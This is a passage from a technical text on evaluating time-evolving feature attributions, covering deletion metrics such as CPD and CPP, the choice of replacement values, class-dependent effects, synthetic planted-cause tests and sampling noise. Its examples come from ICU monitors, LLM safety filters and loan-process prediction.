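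Many alerts also come when the prefix is short. Of the unsafe responses that PGuard detected, it flagged 86.3% within the first tenth of their length. At token 50, a full row of leave-one-out scores takes 1,225 evaluations, about 1% of the number needed at token 500, while integrated gradients with 50 points takes 5,000. Leave-one-out takes fewer evaluations than integrated gradients for prefixes of up to 200 tokens and more for longer ones.

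Computing explanations later requires an accurate record of what the model received. A blood test taken at 2 pm may reach the database at 4 pm with a 2 pm timestamp. If an auditor uses those timestamps to rebuild the 3 pm prefix, it will include a result the model did not yet have. The system should store the inputs in their order of arrival, including any values it filled in, along with the model version, the baseline and the running prediction. If the recomputed prediction differs noticeably from the stored one, something in the record is wrong.

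Storing the prefix also lets an auditor investigate harmful replies that get past the filter in a staged system. Such a reply triggers no alert, so the system doesn't compute an explanation. If a user reports the reply the next day, the auditor can still compute any row of the table and find out what kept the score low.

The system must compute an explanation live when someone needs to see it or act on it at once, as when a nurse responds to an alarm. Even then, it can usually start at the alert, since a second's delay matters little at the bedside. The explainer can also start after a safety filter cuts off a reply, because no further tokens arrive while it runs. Only a few uses need a new explanation at every step. One is a screen that shows influences as they change. Another is a filter that uses attributions to decide whether to fire, for instance by ignoring a high score that comes almost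 entirely from the user's request. That filter must either get the explanation before the next token goes out or hold the reply back until the explanation is ready.

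## Testing whether a trajectory is right

A nurse answering an alarm has no time to check the explanation on the screen, so developers have to test the explanation method beforehand. Nobody knows the correct attributions for a real network, so most tests delete the inputs that the method ranks highest and measure how much the prediction changes.

### Deleting inputs one after another

The cumulative prediction difference (CPD) and cumulative prediction preservation (CPP) come from Jang and colleagues. Write $x_k^{\uparrow}$ for the sequence without its $k$ highest-ranked inputs and $x_k^{\downarrow}$ for the sequence without its $k$ lowest-ranked ones. For $K$ deletions,

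$$\mathrm{CPD} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \big\| F(x_k^{\uparrow}) - F(x_{k+1}^{\uparrow}) \big\|_1, \qquad \mathrm{CPP} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \big\| F(x_k^{\downarrow}) - F(x_{k+1}^{\downarrow}) \big\|_1 .$$

$F$ returns the probabilities of all classes, and the bars denote the sum of the absolute changes in those probabilities. A good ranking has a high CPD and a low CPP. To test an explanation of a change in prediction, Kim and colleagues replace $F$ with the later prediction minus the earlier one.

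Deleting inputs one at a time keeps opposite effects from cancelling out. Jang and colleagues measured how much this matters on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. They ranked measurements by integrated gradients, once with the signs and once by size alone. When they deleted the top 10% at once, the predicted outcome stayed the same for 85.5% of patients with the signed ranking and 97.4% with the unsigned ranking, so the signed ranking looked far better. On CPD over 50 deletions, the unsigned ranking scored better, with 0.342 against 0.248 for the signed ranking.

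Jang and colleagues warn that a method can also inflate its CPD by alternating between inputs that raise the prediction and inputs that lower it, probably because a prediction near 0 or 1 has little room to move further and alternating keeps it in the middle. They therefore rank inputs by the size of their attributions, ignoring sign.

A bigger problem for trajectories is that CPD depends only on the ranking. Suppose input A's correct attribution falls from 0.50 to 0.45 at the next step, while input B's stays at 0.30. An explainer that gives A 0.42 and then 0.48 ranks it first in both rows and gets a perfect result in both, although its revision has the wrong sign. Kim and colleagues also measure the correlation between the size of each attribution and the movement when they delete that input, but this ignores signs too. On MIMIC-III the correlation ranged from 0.02 for LIME to 0.40 for SWING,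 so even the best method's attributions matched the movements only loosely.

### What replaces a deleted input

The model needs some value in place of a deleted reading. Kim and colleagues took one set of SWING attributions on MIMIC-III and changed only the replacement:

| Replacement | CPD | Measure of unrealistic input |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 28.12 | 0.840 |
| Average | 14.85 | 0.222 |
| Previous value (forward-filling) | 12.98 | 0.093 |

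The last column is the error of a generative model, which is large when a record doesn't look like a real patient's. Filling in zeros more than doubled the CPD although the attributions were the same, so part of that score measures how the network reacts to records unlike any it has seen. The CPD of 12.98 differs from the 23.87 that SWING scored with forward-filling in the main comparison. The paper doesn't explain why, so CPD values from different experiments are hard to compare.

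Forward-filling keeps records realistic, but it can't delete a value that hasn't changed. The test therefore can't penalise a method for ignoring a constant reading that the model relies on. This limitation favours SWING, which gives constant vital signs a score of zero.

The values that replace deleted ones can also change which method scores highest. In one of Jang and colleagues' tests on MIMIC-III, their method TIMING tied with GradSHAP at 0.250 when averages replaced the deleted values, and integrated gradients scored 0.243. With zeros, TIMING scored 0.597, integrated gradients 0.549 and GradSHAP 0.522. TIMING and integrated gradients both use zeros as their own baseline in these tests, so replacing deleted values with zeros favours them.

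### Scores that differ between classes

A deletion test can work well for one class and hardly at all for another. In *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) tested five attribution methods on four collections of complete time series. They deleted inputs once from highest-ranked to lowest and once in reverse, and used the average gap between the two resulting probabilities as the score. The best possible score is 1, and 0 means the order of deletion made no difference.

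On a two-class collection called FordB, occlusion scored 0.103 with zeros as replacements. Baer and colleagues then subtracted half the difference between the two classes' scores, which left 0.015. Their sample had equal numbers of both classes, and in that case the adjusted score is simply the score of the worse class. For class scores $a$ and $b$,

$$\frac{a+b}{2} - \frac{|a-b|}{2} = \min(a,b).$$

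One class therefore scored about 0.015 and the other about 0.19. Baer and colleagues suspect that networks learn to link particular replacement values with particular classes. If a flat stretch of zeros is typical of class 0, replacing the evidence in a class 0 series with zeros only supports the class 0 prediction, even if the attributions are right.

The same could happen in a hospital monitor. If repeated values lead the model to predict that a patient is stable, deletions will change its alerts but barely affect its predictions for hours without alerts. Positive labels are rare in the MIMIC-III decompensation data, so an average over all predictions reveals little about alerts. Baer and colleagues recommend reporting each class separately, which for a streaming classifier means separate scores for alerts and for other predictions.

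*Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025) tested which class had the better explanations, using generated data with a known answer. Each series in its eight data sets was random noise containing one pattern, such as a pulse or a wave, at a random position. The pattern was twice as strong or twice as long in class 1 as in class 0. High attributions fell on the pattern more reliably for class 1 in seven of the eight data sets, but the deletion score was better for class 0 in six. The correlation between the two measures ranged from −0.18 to 0.291.

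This disagreement doesn't prove that the deletion test is wrong, because a network can recognise a raised stretch of signal from its edges alone. An attribution that highlights only the edges then describes the network correctly but misses most of the pattern. Comparing an attribution with the pattern tests whether it finds what distinguishes the classes in the data, whereas the deletion test concerns what the model uses.

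### Planted causes

Artificial data are more useful for testing trajectories than for testing single explanations, because their designers know both which inputs should matter and when they should start to matter. In the Spike data of Tonekaboni and colleagues, three series contain spikes, but only a spike in the first changes the label from 0 to 1. Leung and colleagues delayed the change by two steps. In the Switch-Feature data, a hidden state determines which of three series the label depends on. The state has a 95% chance of staying the same at each step, and when it switches, the label depends on a different series.

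If the classifier is accurate, the influence of a delayed spike at step 20 should be near zero in rows 20 and 21 of the influence table, jump in row 22 and then stay high. A real patient record can't be checked this way, because nobody knows the hour at which a laboratory result should begin to affect the model.

The published tests use only part of this information. Both teams gave each input a single score and compared the scores with the known cause, so they didn't check whether the spike's influence began in row 22. The delay still exposed a large difference between methods. It lowered the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.944 to 0.005 for occlusion with sampled values, but only from 0.887 to 0.883 for DeepLIFT. Occlusion, like FIT, scores a reading only when it arrives, before the spike has had any effect.

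These scores also depend on the trained network. On the Spike data without a delay, Tonekaboni and colleagues measured 0.671 for integrated gradients and 0.520 for DeepLIFT. Leung and colleagues used the same kind of data but trained their own network, and they found the reverse order, with 0.378 for integrated gradients and 0.887 for DeepLIFT.

Jang and colleagues point out that a model may not rely on the planted cause at all. If it had learned a shortcut instead, a method that correctly identified the shortcut would score lower when checked against the planted causes. In their version of the Switch-Feature test, the mask-learning method Extrmask had higher precision in finding the planted causes than TIMING (0.978 versus 0.926), but TIMING had the higher CPD (0.208 versus 0.174).

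A hand-written model avoids this doubt. For the toy film-review classifier, the Shapley values of "great" are exactly 2, 2 and 0.5, and the last revision is −1.5. If an explainer returns anything else, the error comes from the explainer. This test runs in seconds and also checks the signs, which CPD can't do, but it doesn't show how well the explainer works on a large network.

### Changes that come from the explainer

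Many explainers use random samples. DeltaSHAP draws random orders of the inputs, FIT and WinIT draw plausible replacement values from a generative model, and TIMING draws random masks. Such a method gives slightly different attributions each time it is run on the same prefix. An input's attribution can therefore change from one step to the next even if the model still treats that input the same way. Prefix differences, leave-one-out scores with a fixed replacement, and ordinary integrated gradients don't have this problem.

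Suppose a neutral fourth piece, "overall", follows the film review. It doesn't interact with the other pieces, so the correct revision of "great" is zero. In a given order, "great" contributes 2 if it comes before the joke ending and −1 if it comes after. These contributions have a standard deviation of 1.5, so an average over 25 random orders has a standard error of $1.5/\sqrt{25} = 0.3$. If each step draws new orders, the revision has a standard error of $\sqrt{2} \times 0.3 = 0.42$. The value displayed for "great" would regularly rise or fall by 0.4 when it should stay the same.

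The first check is to recompute the revision with several new random seeds (the starting values that determine the samples). The spread of the results shows how noisy the estimate is. Here, a revision of 0.3 would be too small to distinguish from zero, but the earlier revision of −1.5 would be large enough.

A long sequence needs a stricter threshold. At token 500 there are 499 revisions, and if the errors are normally distributed, about 23 of them will exceed two standard errors by chance. A reviewer who sorts the revisions by size will see those first. Raising the threshold to about four standard errors keeps the chance of any false alarm in the row near 5%.

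The second check is to reuse the random samples from one step to the next. The variance of a revision is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi_t - \hat\phi_{t-1}) = \mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi_t) + \mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi_{t-1}) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\phi_t, \hat\phi_{t-1}),$$

where $\hat\phi_t$ is the estimated attribution at step $t$. Fresh samples make the last term zero, whereas shared samples usually make it large. In the example, the explainer keeps its 25 orders and inserts "overall" at a random place in each. "Great" and the ending stay in the same relative order, so every contribution of "great" is unchanged and its revision is exactly zero. Kim and colleagues do something similar with GradSHAP, running it on both predictions with a shared baseline before subtracting, though their purpose is to make the attributions add up to the change.

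Reused samples can make a wrong trajectory look steady. If "great" happens to come first in 15 of the 25 orders, its estimate is 0.8 instead of 0.5, and stays there as long as the explainer keeps those orders. Only new seeds reveal this error, so an operator needs both checks.

A revision that passes both checks comes from the model, but it may have little to do with the meaning of the new input. In a transformer, it may only reflect dilution. The small standard errors in published comparisons also don't show whether the explanation is right in a single case. SWING's CPD of 23.87 has a standard error of 0.16, but that is the uncertainty in an average over thousands of patient records, not in the single record a doctor looks at.

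### Smoothing and later steps

Averaging each attribution over the last few steps can reduce the jitter in a display, but it can also hide a real reversal. Suppose a post's leave-one-out scores at five successive steps are 2, 2, −1, 2 and 2. Every three-step average is 1, so the smoothed display never shows that the post briefly counted against the alert. If the score stays at −1 after the reversal, the averages are 1, then 0, then −1, and the sign changes two steps late. A smoothed row also no longer adds up to the current prediction minus the baseline prediction. Averaging over several seeds at the same step reduces the noise without mixing evidence from different steps.

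Ostrowski, Kaczmarek-Majer and Alonso-Moral, in *Consistency of Explanations in Evolving Supervised Learning Contexts*, use smoothing to detect jumps instead of hiding them. Their index forecasts the next attribution $F_t$ from a weighted average of past values and a recent trend. It then penalises departures from the forecast $\hat F_t$:

$$\mathrm{TCI} = 1 - \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T} \frac{r_t^2}{\tau^2 + r_t^2}, \qquad r_t = \frac{F_t - \hat F_t}{s},$$

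where $\tau$ sets the sensitivity and $s$ measures the typical spread of the attributions. A value of 1 means a perfectly predictable series. In a simulation, the team applied two fixed classifiers to successive batches of data and summarised each batch by its median Shapley value. The index picked out batches in which the data had changed, although the classifiers remained accurate throughout.

The index measures steadiness, so a justified reversal normally lowers it as much as noise does. The team says the index doesn't identify the cause of a jump. It can also miss a reversal. The spread $s$ is the median distance from the median, which is zero whenever more than half the values are equal. The column for "great" is 2, 2, 0.5, so $s$ is zero, and the paper's rule for that case gives the highest possible consistency.

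Some scores average over later steps, which an operator can't do when an alert fires. For a reading at hour $t$ and a window of $W$ hours, the "macro" versions of CPD and CPP in *Delta-XAI* rank readings by

$$\bar\phi_{t} = \frac{1}{2W-1} \sum_{T'=t-W+1}^{t+W-1} \phi_{T',t}.$$

The later predictions in this sum don't exist yet when the reading arrives. To test alerts fairly, the evaluator must therefore cut off every record at the alert before computing any average.

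### Partial case histories in an office

Predictive process monitoring forecasts how an ongoing case, such as a loan application, will end. In *Feature Attribution-Based Explainability Analysis of Deep Learning Models in Predictive Process Monitoring*, Sahatova, Oyamada and colleagues (2026) trained LSTMs on the first 30 events of each case and excluded cases in which an event had already revealed the outcome. They used one data set from a lender and one from a Dutch municipality, and the models had AUCs of 85% and 92%.

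The team computed Shapley values for single events and for two kinds of segments. Their own method starts a new segment when an activity rarely follows the one before it. On simulated loan cases with known phase boundaries, it found the boundaries with F1 scores of 0.89 and 0.87.

The test of the attributions replaced the highest-ranked parts, covering 40% of the history, with average values from training cases and measured the relative change in the predicted score. It then did the same with the lower-ranked parts. The table shows the results for the loan data, with the change for high-ranked parts first.

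| What receives a score | Predicted cancellations | Predicted acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| Single events | 0.832 / 0.005 | 0.909 / 0.525 |
| Segments from an earlier method | 0.773 / 0.005 | 1.352 / 0.329 |
| Segments from the new method | 0.769 / 0.008 | 1.278 / 0.233 |

For predicted cancellations, the attributions separated important from unimportant parts very well. The results for predicted acceptances are harder to interpret because the score is the probability of cancellation, which starts near zero, so a rise from 0.04 to 0.09 is a relative change of 1.25. Sahatova and colleagues conclude that single events give slightly more faithful explanations and segments give more readable ones. The figures for cancellations support the claim about faithfulness, but those for acceptances suggest the opposite, with very wide variation between cases. This difference is visible because the results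 are reported separately for each class, as Baer and colleagues recommend.

The explanations were plausible. Repeated loan offers pushed the prediction towards cancellation, and the latest offer often had the strongest effect. Accepted applications that the model wrongly predicted would fail often contained several offers too.

Because every history has 30 events, the study tests one row of the influence table and no trajectories. The segments could still suit a growing case. For each pair of neighbouring activities within a segment, the method adds $-\log p$ to a total, where $p$ is the probability that the second activity follows the first. It adds a fixed amount $\beta$ for each boundary. A boundary removes the $-\log p$ term for the pair it separates, so the total is lowest with a boundary wherever $-\log p > \beta$, or where $p$ is below about 5% if $\beta = 3$. New events therefore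 can't move old boundaries, and successive explanations have matching segments that an analyst can subtract. Repeating the study's search for the best $\beta$ as the case grows could move those boundaries.

### Evidence from users

An explanation can pass all these tests and still fail to help anyone. Kim and colleagues themselves judged whether SWING's explanations made medical sense, by comparing selected cases with published findings. Sahatova and colleagues also judged the readability of their segments themselves, without testing them on loan officers or municipal staff. Hardt and colleagues did use medical raters, but showed them one set of results per alert and no trajectories. None of these studies tested whether an evolving explanation helps its intended users more than a single final one.

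Baer and colleagues note that user studies take a lot of time and money, which is why developers usually rely on computed scores. But even a small study could be useful. Half of a group of moderators would see only the attributions at the alert, and the other half would also see the revisions. If the classifier had planted causes, the experimenter could count how often each group found the right message and measure how long it took. Including a few trajectories with only sampling noise would show whether the moderators read meaning into random movement.
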